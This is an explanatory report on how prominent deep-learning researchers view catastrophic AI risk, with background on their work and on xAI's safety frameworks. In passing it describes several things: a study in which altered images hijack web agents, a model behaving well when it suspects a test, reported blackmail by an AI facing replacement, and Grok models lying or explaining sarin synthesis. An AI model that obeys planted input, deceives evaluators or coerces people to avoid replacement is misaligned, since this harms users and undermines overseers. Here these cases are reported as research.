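Ghahramani is the only one of the three with known research on AI's social harms. His profile page at Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, *Zoubin Ghahramani*, includes a 2019 paper on fairness, meaning that an automated decision should not discriminate between groups such as men and women. The method trains a classifier to make accurate decisions while another part of the same network tries to detect the person's group from the classifier's internal representation. The classifier learns to make that detection fail. A 2018 paper on the same page is about making a network's internal representations understandable to people. Such interpretability research has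 since become important to people who worry about catastrophe, because they hope it will let developers check what goals an AI system is actually pursuing. The 2018 paper has a more general purpose, and he doesn't commit to a view on human extinction in either paper.

It is unclear whether Mnih or Graves has co-authored safety research. Their best-known papers are about capability, but researchers at large laboratories often contribute to dozens of projects.

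### Their remarks on risk

No statement by Mnih about AI risk has turned up, which puts him at the lowest level of the scale. The closest thing to a public account of what his work is for is a post about DQN on Google's research site, in which Kumaran and Hassabis hoped that such algorithms would lead to discoveries in climate science, physics, medicine and genomics. The post is not evidence of Mnih's opinion, because he is not one of its authors and it was written about a company achievement.

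A hopeful statement like this one may not reveal much about its writer's view of risk. The post does not mention any danger, yet Hassabis later signed the CAIS statement, as did Legg and Silver, who also worked with Mnih on the *Nature* paper. Someone could evidently help build DQN and still take extinction risk seriously, but that doesn't show what Mnih thinks.

People at Google DeepMind, where Mnih works, can also talk openly about AI risk. Fortune (2026) reported in August that Lila Ibrahim, the company's chief AI readiness officer, put the odds of human extinction from AI at "not zero" and declined to guess further. She added that it would "be irresponsible of us not to talk about existential risk". Her job title covers preparing for AI, so journalists have an obvious reason to ask her about it, but there is no sign that one has ever asked Mnih.

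Graves spoke to journalists while he was at DeepMind, but his surviving remarks are technical. In October 2016 he explained to Gibney (2016), a reporter for *Nature*, how the differentiable neural computer might answer questions whose answers nobody had written down. For example, it could combine facts from two people's Wikipedia pages to work out whether they had lived in the same country at the same time. ITPro's *Google DeepMind just learned to read the London Underground map* repeats a comment he made to *Wired*, that normal neural networks cannot keep a piece of information indefinitely. Gibney's article also mentions human-level AI, but it was Bengio, not Graves, whom she quoted as saying the work was important for reaching it.

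The best-known interview with Graves is about the Atari project. The Victoria and Albert Museum in London interviewed him for *The Future Starts Here*, an exhibition that ran from May to November 2018. According to the V&A's *Interview with DeepMind*, Graves explained that the work pointed towards research on "grand human challenges" such as health care and climate change. This is the museum's wording, and no recording or transcript has turned up, so his own words and the questions are unknown. The museum may have asked him about dangers and left out the answer.

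We might learn more about DeepMind than about Graves even from a full transcript. The museum introduced him as a research scientist at the company, and the examples closely match the ones from climate science and medicine in Kumaran and Hassabis's post three years earlier. Graves may well have believed what he said, but employees who present a company's project to the public normally mention the benefits the company emphasises, so his remark is best treated as a company message he was willing to deliver.

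Graves had a better opportunity to give a personal view at a talk that the gallery Drawing Room announced for 20 June 2018. The artist David Musgrave devised the event, *The End of Human Magic*, to discuss what accelerating AI means for human expression. Graves was to consider where creativity might lie in "the billions of numbers processed by artificial neural networks", and how simple mathematics could do what brains do. The programme also included military drones, but in Musgrave's half. No account of what Graves said has turned up.

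His 2025 article is the longest statement in his own words. It covers the history of Bayesian flow networks, how they work and what they might become, and it doesn't mention safety, misuse or AGI. The omission is very weak evidence of indifference, because technical articles on company websites seldom discuss these subjects. A reader might still expect a line about misuse, since his method generates proteins and some researchers worry that AI tools for biology could help people design weapons.

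Graves therefore belongs at the lowest level of the scale, with Mnih. His comment about health care and climate change doesn't count as a general remark on responsible AI, the second level, because he was predicting that a technology would be useful. There is no record of him saying how people ought to develop it.

Ghahramani does reach the second level. *Zoubin Ghahramani appointed Deputy Director of the new Leverhulme Centre* (University of Cambridge, 2016) includes a statement he gave when Cambridge announced the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. He said that machines now had near-human abilities at many cognitive tasks, such as recognising images and driving cars. He added that "we need to understand where this is all leading" and to make sure that machine intelligence research "continues to benefit humanity".

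The word "continues" implies that the research was already beneficial, and Ghahramani named no particular danger. St John's College's *Johnian to head-up pioneering new research centre* sets his statement beside a much starker one from the physicist Stephen Hawking, that human-level AI would probably be "either the best or worst thing ever to happen to humanity". Ghahramani's statement is compatible with Hawking's, but equally compatible with the view that the worst realistic outcome is unemployment or biased software.

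Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who then ran CSER, helped develop the proposal for the centre. He told St John's College that it would build on CSER's work on "the risks posed by high-level AI" and put those concerns in a broader context that included autonomous weapons and responsible development. Ghahramani introduced Hawking's speech at the launch in October 2016, according to the University of Cambridge's *Zoubin Ghahramani and Adrian Weller involved with the Centre* (2016). Ghahramani remained the centre's deputy academic director until March 2021.

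Someone who thought the long-term risks of AI absurd would probably not have done this for five years. But the centre's agenda was broad, and its members held different views of the danger. Margaret Boden, a cognitive scientist who also spoke at the launch, saw the "grave dangers" in AI's limitations and in people's uncritical use of it, which is nearly the opposite of Hinton's fear that AI will become too capable. Ghahramani could have joined out of concern about extinction, interest in fairness or curiosity. His role is good evidence that he thought AI's long-term effects deserved serious study, but not that he held a specific view on catastrophic risk. If the unconfirmed Asilomar signature is genuine, he would move up to the fourth level.

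Nothing comparable has turned up from Ghahramani's years at Google. MIT Technology Review's *Zoubin Ghahramani*, a speaker profile for one of the magazine's events, gives his title at Google DeepMind, so it dates from after the 2023 merger. It lists his posts and research interests but not what he said on stage. He gave up his role at the Leverhulme Centre the same year he became head of Google Brain. No public explanation from him has turned up, but the workload of the new job would be enough to explain it.

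The films from Ghahramani's Cambridge years are the most likely place to find a more specific remark. The Leverhulme Centre's page lists a short interview from July 2017 in which he explains machine learning, and another film from the same conference in which he appears with Stuart Russell. A University of Cambridge film, *AI: Life in the age of intelligent machines*, is more relevant because he, Ó hÉigeartaigh and other researchers discuss what could follow from building systems "that think far beyond human abilities". One clear sentence from him on that question could raise him to the third level of the scale, although it would show what he thought several years before Hinton changed his mind.

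## What does Ruslan Salakhutdinov think of Hinton's warnings?

In a January 2025 interview, Salakhutdinov accepted that AI might become very dangerous and agreed with Hinton that safety research needs more resources, but he did not expect machines to take control from people. He had sounded less concerned in 2023. His recent research is on AI agents, which carry out tasks instead of only answering questions, and he says they bring new risks.

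### Learning one layer at a time

Salakhutdinov started his doctorate in Toronto around 2005, just as Hinton began to promote deep learning, the training of networks with many layers. Such networks were hard to train at the time because the usual method works backwards from the error at the output, and the corrections often became too small to be useful before they reached the first layers.

In 2006 Hinton and two other colleagues published a way around this problem, the deep belief network, which learns one layer at a time. Hinton and Salakhutdinov used the same idea that year to compress images. The building block is a restricted Boltzmann machine. It has a layer of visible units for the data, such as pixels, and a layer of hidden units, with connections only between the two layers. It assigns an energy to every combination of visible states *v* and hidden states *h*:

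E(v, h) = −Σ aᵢvᵢ − Σ bⱼhⱼ − Σ vᵢWᵢⱼhⱼ

*Wᵢⱼ* is the strength of the connection between pixel *i* and hidden unit *j*, while *a* and *b* set how readily each unit switches on by itself. The lower the energy of a combination, the more probable it is. Training lowers the energy of real images relative to images that the network produces itself:

1. The network takes in a real image, and each hidden unit switches on with a probability that depends on the pixels it is connected to.
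2. The network reconstructs the image from the hidden units, then works out the hidden units again from the reconstruction.
3. Each connection changes in proportion to how much more often its two units are on together for real images than for reconstructions. If the figures are 70% and 50%, and the learning rate is 0.1, the connection grows by 0.1 × (0.7 − 0.5) = 0.02.
4. When the layer has learned enough, its hidden units supply the data for a second machine on top of it, and so on upwards.
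5. The usual backwards method then fine-tunes the whole stack, which now starts from sensible settings.

The first four steps need no labels. Hinton and Salakhutdinov reduced images of handwritten digits from 784 pixels to 30 numbers and rebuilt them with an average squared error of 3.00. The standard linear method, also limited to 30 numbers, had an error of 13.87.

Salakhutdinov and Hinton then introduced the deep Boltzmann machine in 2009, the year Salakhutdinov finished his doctorate. In a deep belief network, only the top two layers influence each other in both directions. In the new model, all the connections are two-way, so a middle layer has to fit both the pixels below it and the more abstract features above it. This helps with ambiguous input, such as a smudged stroke that could belong to a 4 or a 9, but the layers need several rounds of calculation to settle. The new model misread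 0.95% of the digits in a standard test, compared with about 1.2% for a deep belief network.

Researchers largely abandoned layer-by-layer training within a few years, once they had more labelled data, faster chips and better types of unit. But developers of large language models still follow the same general order, training on raw data first and adjusting the result afterwards.

### From Apple to a forecasting company

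After a postdoc at MIT, Salakhutdinov taught at Toronto, then moved to Carnegie Mellon University in 2016. That October he announced that he was joining Apple as director of AI research while continuing to work at the university (Vanian, 2016, *Apple Just Hired This Artificial Intelligence Expert*). He left Apple in 2020. By 2025 he was also vice president of research for generative AI at Meta, according to his Vector Institute speaker biography, *Ruslan Salakhutdinov*.

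His newest venture is Sooth, which he founded with Yaser Sheikh in January 2026, according to Felicis' *Our seed investment in Sooth*. The company builds AI models that estimate how likely particular geopolitical and market events are. Bloomberg's *AI Pioneers Back Startup Building Models to Predict Events* reported in April 2026 that it was raising about $50 million at a valuation of roughly $335 million. Felicis, one of the investors, calls its technology "the next leg of the race to AGI" and lists defence among its first markets. This is an investor's sales pitch, so it doesn't show what Salakhutdinov thinks about the dangers of AGI.

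### The January 2025 interview

When Scott Douglas Jacobsen brought up Hinton's warnings early in their conversation in *Shaping the Future*, Salakhutdinov replied mostly with other people's opinions. He gave his own opinion, his clearest statement on catastrophic risk, much later, when asked why robots still could not unload a dishwasher.

Salakhutdinov said that Hinton, the former Google chief Eric Schmidt and others were warning about AI because they saw "a non-zero chance these models will become very dangerous". He added, "And I buy that." This commits him to very little, because a non-zero chance could be one in a million or Hinton's 10%. He did not give a probability or say how the danger would arise or how many people it might kill.

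He then rejected "the whole Skynet future", which he described as one where AI systems decide they do not need humans and have full control. Skynet is the military AI that turns against humanity in the *Terminator* films. "I don't see that in the future," he said, but he immediately added that it is hard to predict what will happen in five to ten years.

This is his main disagreement with Hinton, who regards a loss of control as a serious possibility. But the comparison with Skynet doesn't address Hinton's argument about subgoals, which doesn't require armed robots or machines that hate people. Salakhutdinov rejected the outcome without saying which step he thinks would fail. His position doesn't rule out other kinds of disaster, such as people misusing AI, but he didn't say whether he meant those by "very dangerous".

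He gave more reasons for his view that nobody can forecast AI more than about five years ahead. Ten years earlier, he said, people would have expected creative writing and picture-making to be much harder for machines than unloading a dishwasher, and the opposite happened. Developers use scaling laws to estimate how well a large model will do before paying to train it. They train a series of small models, plot how accuracy improves with more data and computing power, and extend the curve. But Salakhutdinov pointed out that nobody has been able to say how much data and computing power would produce AGI.

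He saw reasons to expect both faster and slower progress. Models were getting better at reasoning, and letting them compute for longer on a hard problem improved their answers. But developers had already used most of the text on the internet, and "there's no second or third Internet". He guessed that progress would eventually hit a ceiling and that the last 10% or 15% would be difficult. He noted that Hinton's own forecast had changed too, from less than 100 years to around 30 and then perhaps 10.

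If nobody can see more than five years ahead, then nobody can confidently predict a takeover in ten years or rule one out. Salakhutdinov seems to have accepted this, because he followed his remarks on Skynet with "So, we need to consider everything."

Salakhutdinov had also recently asked Hinton, "Why are you so worried?" As he remembered it, Hinton was worried but mainly wanted to make sure some resources went to safety research, making systems more robust, and understanding the economy and job losses. Salakhutdinov said such work had never been the priority, and he agreed that there should be more of it because most researchers were focused on making models more capable.

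Salakhutdinov's version of Hinton's answer is much milder than what Hinton says in public. Hinton may have chosen the request that a sceptical former student was most likely to accept, or Salakhutdinov may have best remembered the part he agreed with. Salakhutdinov introduced the answer with "I think he was saying", and no account from Hinton has turned up. The two agree only on a policy that makes sense even if the chance of catastrophe is small. Salakhutdinov did not call for developers to slow down.

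The published interview quotes Salakhutdinov as saying that "we will probably go to the point of existential risk", but this is not good evidence of his own view, because it comes in a muddled passage where he is summarising what two opposing groups believe. Read on its own, the sentence would make him seem more alarmed than Hinton. His explicit remarks about Skynet are much more reliable evidence of what he thinks.

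He therefore reaches the third level of the scale, a specific view on catastrophic risk.

### Less worried in 2023

Tencent News interviewed him in 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT. The English version in circulation seems to be a translation back from Chinese, so its exact wording is unreliable, but his position is clear. He said AI researchers had split into a camp that feared for humanity's survival and a camp that saw mainly opportunities, and he placed himself in the second. He said he had never met anyone smarter than Hinton, but he did not think AI had reached a stage where people needed to worry about it. His biggest immediate concern was misinformation, especially cheap fake voices and videos.

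He nevertheless called Hinton's argument reasonable and said he did not dispute it. As Salakhutdinov explained it, a person needs about twenty years to become very good in a field, whereas a digital system spread over tens of thousands of chips can read the whole internet in days. If this continues, superintelligence becomes likely, and it would bring risks. But he objected that language models learn patterns in text and have no experience of the physical world, so he could not see them making decisions against humans. He also thought AI smarter than people was still a long way off.

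This is the only reason he is known to have given for doubting a takeover, and it is weaker now than when he gave it. The manipulation Hinton fears requires understanding people more than understanding physics. The limitation was also temporary. By January 2025 Salakhutdinov himself expected future models to learn from images, video and speech as well as text.

Salakhutdinov moved slightly closer to Hinton's view between the two interviews. In 2023 he saw no need to worry yet, but in 2025 he accepted that models might become very dangerous and wanted more people working on safety. Part of the change may come from the questions, since Tencent News had asked whether he was an optimist or a pessimist. He rejected the idea of a machine takeover both times. No later statement from him on catastrophic risk has turned up, so it is unknown whether the progress of the past two years has changed his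 mind.

The 2023 interview may also explain why his name is missing from the CAIS statement. If he thought AI was not yet worth worrying about, he had little reason to call extinction risk a global priority. He has not said whether he considered signing.

Tencent News also asked Salakhutdinov about a *New Yorker* cartoon of robots enslaving people, which he had reposted with the comment that it basically showed the present situation. He said it was a joke, but someone who saw only the post could have taken him for a pessimist.

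### Can people trust agents with whole tasks?

In 2025 Salakhutdinov told Jacobsen that AI was still too unreliable for people to hand over whole tasks. A system that gets things right 80% of the time is impressive in a demonstration, but nobody wants an assistant that books one flight in five incorrectly. For the same reason, he said, AI was helping programmers but had not replaced them. He offered this to explain why AGI had not arrived and did not claim that unreliable systems were safe.

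His own group has since measured the problem in *Odysseys* (Jang, Koh and colleagues, 2026), a set of 200 long web tasks published in April and based partly on volunteers' browsing histories. An easy task might involve finding a recipe, checking whether a shop has a certain pot in light green, and finding a repair video. A hard one is to plan a trip to all 30 major-league baseball stadiums, with a real game at each. The team broke each task into about six requirements and had another AI model check each one against the agent's actions and screenshots.

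The best agent, which used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, met 68.9% of the requirements on average but completed only 44.5% of the tasks in full. If it had failed requirements at random, it would have completed only about 10% of the tasks (0.689^6 ≈ 0.1), so its failures must have clustered in certain tasks. This makes delegation more practical than you would expect from the average, provided the user can tell in advance which tasks the agent will manage.

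Newer models have overtaken those Jang and colleagues tested. In its *GPT-6 Astra* announcement, OpenAI reports that the model set a new state of the art in using computers and browsers, and that it needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of the levels of ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games. The best score Snorkel AI lists for Terminal-Bench 4.1, a regularly updated set of software-engineering tasks, is 71.2%, still below the 80% that Salakhutdinov called insufficient. However, designers of such tests choose tasks that are difficult for current agents.

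His argument now holds for some kinds of work but not for others, depending on how often an agent makes mistakes and how hard they are to find and undo. A programmer can test an agent's code and discard a bad attempt, so an agent that succeeds 70% of the time is worth trusting with a whole coding job, but a traveller may not discover a wrong booking until they get to the airport.

Greater reliability doesn't make agents safer in Hinton's sense, since a competent agent with a harmful goal does more damage than an incompetent one. *Odysseys* measures capability, scoring agents on success and on how few steps they need. Salakhutdinov has also co-authored research that measures one kind of safety. In work first released in 2024, a team led by Chen Henry Wu that included Salakhutdinov tested whether an outsider could hijack a web agent by altering a single image on a page, such as the photo in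 a seller's listing. The changes were too small for a person to notice, but in up to 67% of attempts the agent pursued the attacker's goal instead of the user's.

The experiment concerns misuse by people, not whether an agent would resist human control on its own. But it is relevant to a worry he raised with Jacobsen, that risks grow when people move from asking a system questions to giving it tasks. A hijacked agent can go beyond a chatbot's bad answers and act with the user's accounts and money.

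## What did Jimmy Ba say and do about risk at xAI?

Ba is the only one of the five who co-founded a frontier AI developer, xAI, and press reports credit him with leading safety work there. No source explains what that work involved, and no statement by him on catastrophic risk has turned up. The closest is the post he wrote when he left xAI in February 2026, in which he predicted that AI would soon begin to improve itself and sounded more excited than afraid.

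### Adam

Long before xAI, Ba was well known for Adam, a method of training neural networks that he and Diederik Kingma published in December 2014. They had contributed equally, so they flipped a coin over a video call to decide whose name came first.

To train a network, a program measures the error on a batch of examples and calculates the gradient, which shows how the error would change if each connection grew slightly stronger. It then adjusts the strength of every connection a little in the direction that reduces the error. Choosing the size of the adjustment is difficult because each batch gives a somewhat different gradient. Some connections also have gradients thousands of times larger than others, so a step that suits one can be much too large for another.

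Adam gives each connection its own step. In the method that Kingma and Ba (2014) describe in *Adam*, the program keeps two running averages for every connection, one of the gradient *g* and one of its square:

m = 0.9 × (old m) + 0.1 × g

v = 0.999 × (old v) + 0.001 × g²

Both averages start at zero, which makes them too small at first. To correct this after *t* steps, the program divides *m* by 1 − 0.9^t and *v* by 1 − 0.999^t. It then uses the corrected values, *m̂* and *v̂*, to change the connection's strength θ (theta):

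new θ = old θ − α × m̂ / (√v̂ + ε)

The step size α (alpha) is normally 0.001, and ε (epsilon) is a tiny number that prevents division by zero.

Suppose the first gradient is 4. Then *m* is 0.4 and *v* is 0.016, and the correction turns them into 4 and 16. The connection's strength falls by 0.001 × 4/√16 = 0.001. A first gradient of 0.04 would also give a step of 0.001, because the size of the gradient cancels out. Without the correction, the step would be more than three times as large.

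If the next gradient is −2, the two batches' gradients point in opposite directions. The corrected averages become about 0.84 and 10, and the connection changes by only 0.00027. Adam therefore takes nearly full steps when successive gradients point the same way and shorter ones when they don't.

Part of the idea came from Hinton, who had already proposed RMSProp with his student Tijmen Tieleman. RMSProp also divides by the typical size of recent gradients, and Graves had used a version of it in 2013. Kingma and Ba mainly added a running average of the gradient itself and a correction for starting the averages at zero.

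In one of Kingma and Ba's tests, a program learned to classify film reviews from the 10,000 most frequent words. Most of these words are missing from any one review, so their connections rarely receive a gradient. Adam learned as quickly as AdaGrad, an older method suited to such data, and faster than ordinary gradient descent. On handwritten digits, with an equally simple model, Adam only matched a good version of ordinary gradient descent. Kingma and Ba's proof that Adam works covered only problems whose error has a single valley, which excludes neural networks. Other researchers found a mistake in the proof in 2018.

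Engineers adopted Adam anyway because it usually worked with little adjustment. A large language model has billions of connections, and nobody could choose a step for each by hand. Adam does need extra memory to store two more numbers per connection. The *Gradient Descent Algorithm Survey* (2025) still lists Adam among the most commonly used methods of its kind, and developers trained many well-known language models with a later variant, AdamW.

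### A founder with a safety role

Ba was one of xAI's twelve founding members in 2023. According to Business Today's *Elon Musk's xAI sees co-founder exit, Jimmy Ba bids farewell* (2026), he contributed to the research behind Grok 3 and Grok 4, two versions of the company's AI model.

The evidence for Ba's safety role at xAI is two short descriptions from the week he left. Nolan (2026) wrote in *X-odus*, an article for Fortune, that he "led research and safety efforts". Arbiterz's *Sixth xAI Co-Founder Exits Company Following Internal Tensions* says he oversaw "research, safety and enterprise initiatives". Either phrase could mean that he set the company's policy on catastrophic risk, supervised the engineers who trained Grok to refuse dangerous requests, or just had the safety staff reporting to him.

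It is also unclear how much authority Ba had by the end. Wayt (2025), in *xAI*, an organisation chart for The Information dated November 2025, called two other co-founders, Tony Wu and Guodong Zhang, "two of the most important figures" at the company. xAI also had an outside safety adviser, Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, which hosts the CAIS statement.

### What xAI published on risk

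At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, xAI and other developers promised to assess the risks of their models and be open about the results. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, found in February 2025 that most of the sixteen companies, including xAI, had not fully kept their promises.

xAI then published three versions of a risk policy while Ba was there. They are xAI's draft *Risk Management Framework* (2025), xAI's final *Risk Management Framework* (2025) and xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), which the company wrote to comply with a new Californian law.

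| | Draft, February 2025 | Final version, August 2025 | Revision, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Future models only | xAI's models, such as Grok | xAI's models, such as Grok |
| Harm that counts as catastrophic | Over 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, through misuse | Same | Over 50 people dead or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage, including through loss of control |
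| Limit for misuse | Example scores on six tests | Model answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted biology and chemistry questions | Same |
| Limit for loss of control | Example scores for lying and for four measures of a model's values | Model lies less than half the time on an honesty test | Same |
| Who is responsible | "Risk owners", for instance one each for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control | Unnamed risk owners | Unnamed risk owners, who also carry out audits and watch for incidents |

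The largest change concerns the danger Hinton describes. In the draft, xAI proposed to measure whether its models cared about gaining power, spreading copies of systems like themselves, or protecting their values from modification, which are close to the subgoals Hinton fears. By August xAI had kept only the honesty limit, and it did not explain why. It now called loss-of-control scenarios "speculative and difficult to precisely specify", though it also accepted that AI systems might develop values at odds with humanity's interests and cause widespread harm.

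xAI was also late. It had promised to update the draft within three months, and Çelebi (2025), in *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now*, reported that it missed its deadline of 10 May. In July it released Grok 4 without a system card, the safety report that developers usually publish with a new model. According to Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*, Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at the rival company Anthropic, called this "reckless". Hendrycks answered that xAI had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but he gave no results. A report on Grok 4 finally appeared in August, together with the framework.

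The most detailed criticism came about two weeks later in *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on the blog AI Lab Watch. It mainly criticized the honesty test, MASK, which compares what a model says under pressure with what it says when asked neutrally. In one example, a customer asks the model, which is playing a marketing assistant at San Diego Zoo, whether the zoo has living woolly mammoths. MASK counts the reply as a lie if it contradicts the model's neutral answer. The blogger objected that this measures willingness to say what an employer wants, which has little to do with whether a model secretly pursues its own goals. A model with such goals could also behave well whenever it suspected a test.

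xAI had conceded part of this, writing that a model may change its behaviour if it recognises a test. But the company did not keep even to its own limit. About a week after publishing the framework, it announced a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, that lied 71.9% of the time on MASK. xAI argued that this was not a serious concern because few people would use the model as a general assistant, but the framework made no exception for coding models.

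The same blogger found that Grok 4 would still explain how to make the nerve gas sarin after xAI had announced safeguards, though it soon stopped. A later copy of *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* includes a paragraph that xAI had deleted from its Grok 4 report. In it, xAI wrote that the UK AI Security Institute had tested the model without safeguards and found a plausible risk that it could help a non-expert make a chemical or biological weapon, as other leading models could. It is not known why xAI deleted the paragraph.

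Common Sense Media (2026), an American group that reviews technology for families, found in January that Grok had also enabled the wide distribution of fake sexual images of real people, including children and teenagers. This harm is serious, but it is not a catastrophic risk in the sense used here.

Neither the three frameworks nor these critics mention Ba. If Fortune's description is right, he held a senior safety post at a company whose safety practice drew justified criticism, but the record doesn't show which decisions were his. He may have written the policies, argued unsuccessfully for stricter ones, or had little to do with them.

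### The farewell post

Ba announced his departure on X on 10 February 2026, a day after Wu announced his. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Leadership Shakeup Deepens at xAI as Two Co Founders Exit* quotes most of the post. Ba gave "enormous thanks" to Musk and described xAI's mission as pushing humanity up the "Kardashev tech tree", a reference to a scale that ranks civilisations by how much energy they use. He went on:

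- People were heading for a time when good tools would make them a hundred times as productive.
- "Recursive self improvement loops likely go live in the next 12mo."
- It was time to "recalibrate my gradient on the big picture".
- 2026 would be "likely the busiest (and most consequential) year for the future of our species".

A gradient determines the direction in which a training program adjusts a model, so the third remark is a specialist's joke about changing direction. Ba did not say what his new direction was, and "the big picture" could refer to his career as easily as to humanity's future.

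The post can be read as a warning. Ba, who reportedly led safety work, expected AI to start improving itself within a year, and he resigned to rethink. Many people who fear a loss of control regard recursive self-improvement as the most dangerous step, because systems could become far more capable before anyone noticed and corrected a fault. The Asilomar principles of 2017 called for strict controls on it. Ba also referred to "the future of our species", which is strong language for a post that only announces a job change.

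The Decoder's *Half of xAI's co-founders have now left Elon Musk's AI startup* (2026) instead took the forecast to describe "promising prospects", which fits Ba's words better. He placed the forecast straight after his remark about productivity, as if both were good news, and he mentioned no danger and asked for no safeguard. According to Business Today, he said he was "so proud" of the team's work and would "stay close as a friend of the team". The only word that might suggest alarm is "consequential", but it could describe a year of medical breakthroughs as well as a year of disaster.

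But Ba's cheerful tone is weak evidence of what he believes, because people rarely mention their fears when thanking former colleagues. Wu was just as upbeat in his post, writing that a "small team armed with AIs" "can move mountains".

Ba also did not say he was leaving because of risk. Daily Sabah's *Exodus grows as 2 co-founders of Elon Musk's xAI resign* cites a Financial Times report that his resignation followed tensions in his technical team over demands to improve the performance of xAI's models. He did not immediately respond to a request for comment on that report. On the evening of his departure, Musk told staff that some people are "better suited for the early stages of a company". A dispute about performance is the best-supported explanation so far, though it comes from unnamed insiders.

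The post is therefore not a public stance on AI risk. Ba touched on what self-improving AI would mean for people, but he did not say whether it could harm them or make a general call for AI to be safe. He stays at the lowest level of the scale with Mnih and Graves, although he came closer to the subject than they did.

### How Babuschkin explained his departure

Igor Babuschkin, another co-founder, had left xAI six months earlier and gave safety as his reason. SiliconANGLE's *Igor Babuschkin, co-founder of Elon Musk's xAI, is leaving the company* (2025) reports that he announced on 13 August 2025 that he would focus on AI that is "safe and beneficial to humanity". He attributed this to a dinner with Max Tegmark, founder of the Future of Life Institute. The Decoder reports that Tegmark showed him a photo of his two young sons and asked how to design AI so that future generations could grow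 up safely.

Babuschkin planned to support research and start-ups working on AI safety through a new firm, Babuschkin Ventures. The Decoder calls it a safety fund, while Nolan calls it a venture capital firm. The difference matters because a venture firm normally expects a return, and much safety research produces nothing to sell. The amount of money that has gone to research is not known.

His reasons for leaving are much clearer than Ba's. He had put his concern on record by signing the CAIS statement in 2023, and when he resigned he said what he was leaving to do. He also stayed on good terms with Musk, who replied, "We wouldn't be here without you." Ba could have mentioned safety in his own farewell and still kept it warm. He didn't, perhaps because safety was not his reason for leaving or because he preferred to keep it to himself.

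### Since February 2026

No record has turned up of anything Ba has done or said since leaving, including any new job or any explanation of his forecast. In March, Zhang left xAI too, and Bloomberg's *Musk Pledges to Rebuild xAI as Another Co-Founder Departs* (2026) quotes Musk as saying the company "was not built right first time around". In November, Zhang and two other co-founders, Zihang Dai and Manuel Kroiss, launched Epochal, a company that trains AI to predict events. *Three xAI co-founders launch Epochal to teach AI to predict the future* (Constantin, 2026) does not list Ba among the founders.

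xAI's safety policy also outlasted him. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), from April, applies the December framework. By June, xAI (2026) had a plainer definition of loss of control, in which people can no longer "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model".

Ba's forecast runs until about 10 February 2027, and whether it comes true depends on what he meant by "go live". If AI systems only have to help write their successors' code, the loop was already running when he wrote. A year earlier, xAI had proposed tracking how much of the company's code Grok produced. Under a stricter meaning, AI systems choose the experiments, run them and train a better system, which then does the same with little human direction. No report of a developer running such a loop has turned up, and investors are still paying people to build one. In November, *Noeri raises $110m from Menlo and Nvidia for self-improving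 AI* (Dina, 2026) reported on a laboratory that two Stanford professors, Yejin Choi and Carlos Guestrin, had founded for this purpose.

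## Why might someone who builds frontier AI say little about its dangers?

A researcher may be silent about catastrophic risk for at least seven reasons, which are hard to tell apart from the outside. They may think the risk is small, be undecided, or be worried but feel constrained by an employer. They may fear for their reputation or funding, leave the matter to safety specialists, or dislike publicity. It may also be that nobody has asked them. Several of these reasons can apply at once.

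| Explanation | Evidence that would support it | Evidence on the five |
|---|---|---|
| Thinks the risk small | A dismissive remark, in public or private | Salakhutdinov rejects a machine takeover but accepts that AI may become very dangerous |
| Is undecided | A remark that nobody can know | Salakhutdinov doubts that anyone can forecast AI more than about five years ahead |
| Is worried but constrained by an employer | A restrictive contract, a blocked interview, or more speech after leaving | No contract or blocked interview found; no statement found from Graves or Ba since they left |
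| Fears for reputation or funding | Private worry alongside public silence | None found |
| Leaves it to specialists | Passing questions on to safety staff | None found |
| Dislikes publicity | Few interviews on any subject | Possible for Mnih; unlikely for Salakhutdinov, who gives long interviews |
| Was never asked | Interviews that skip the subject | Salakhutdinov's known views come from interviews; no sign that anyone has asked Mnih |

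### Belief, doubt and deference

Someone who thinks the danger is tiny has little reason to bring it up, and may never have looked into it. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts on how well they knew the main ideas in AI safety and how they reacted to the arguments. Those who knew least were also the least concerned about catastrophe. Only about a fifth of all respondents had heard of "instrumental convergence", the technical term for the idea behind Hinton's argument about subgoals. Yet more than three-quarters agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

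The survey can't show whether people are calm because they don't know the arguments, or whether they don't bother with the arguments because they are calm. Either way, the result is an expert on neural networks who has little to say about extinction. That would be a much more ordinary explanation than a gag order, but nobody has published a test of whether it fits any of the five researchers.

People who are undecided about AI risk can still discuss it in public. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, gave a long interview to the 80,000 Hours podcast not long after the pause letter of 2023. According to *Rohin Shah on DeepMind*, he has seen no convincing argument that frontier AI will be dangerous unless someone prevents it, or that it will be safe on its own. But Shah works on risk, and a colleague who works on something else can have the same doubts and never mention them.

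Shah also described machine learning as a field "fairly allergic to conceptual arguments". Theories of how neural networks work have often failed to predict experiments, so researchers want to see a result before they believe a claim. The case for extinction risk depends heavily on reasoning about systems more capable than any that exist, so a good experimentalist might reasonably withhold judgement. That position is harder to hold now than when Shah spoke. In July 2025 Hinton cited a test in which an AI learned from an engineer's emails that he was having an affair and was about to replace the AI, which then came up with a plan to blackmail him.

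A researcher might also stay quiet out of modesty. Shah was sceptical of activism on AI risk, and of advocacy by people who haven't spent much time on it, because the issues are subtle and even full-time specialists get them wrong. If a specialist gives that advice, a colleague in another department could follow it in good faith. A sign of this motive would be a researcher referring a journalist's question about extinction to the safety team, but no example from the five has turned up.

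Someone who builds frontier AI may say little about its dangers because nobody has asked. Salakhutdinov is the only one of the five with a known specific view on catastrophic risk, and he gave it in two interviews after the interviewers raised the subject or something close to it. Without those interviews, he would seem as silent on the subject as Mnih.

### Ridicule, funding and what colleagues believe

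The best evidence on what AI researchers feel able to say comes from anonymous interviews. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier AI companies, four had previously worked at one, and nine were academics. The questions were mostly about AI that does AI research, and 20 of the 25 called automating this research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

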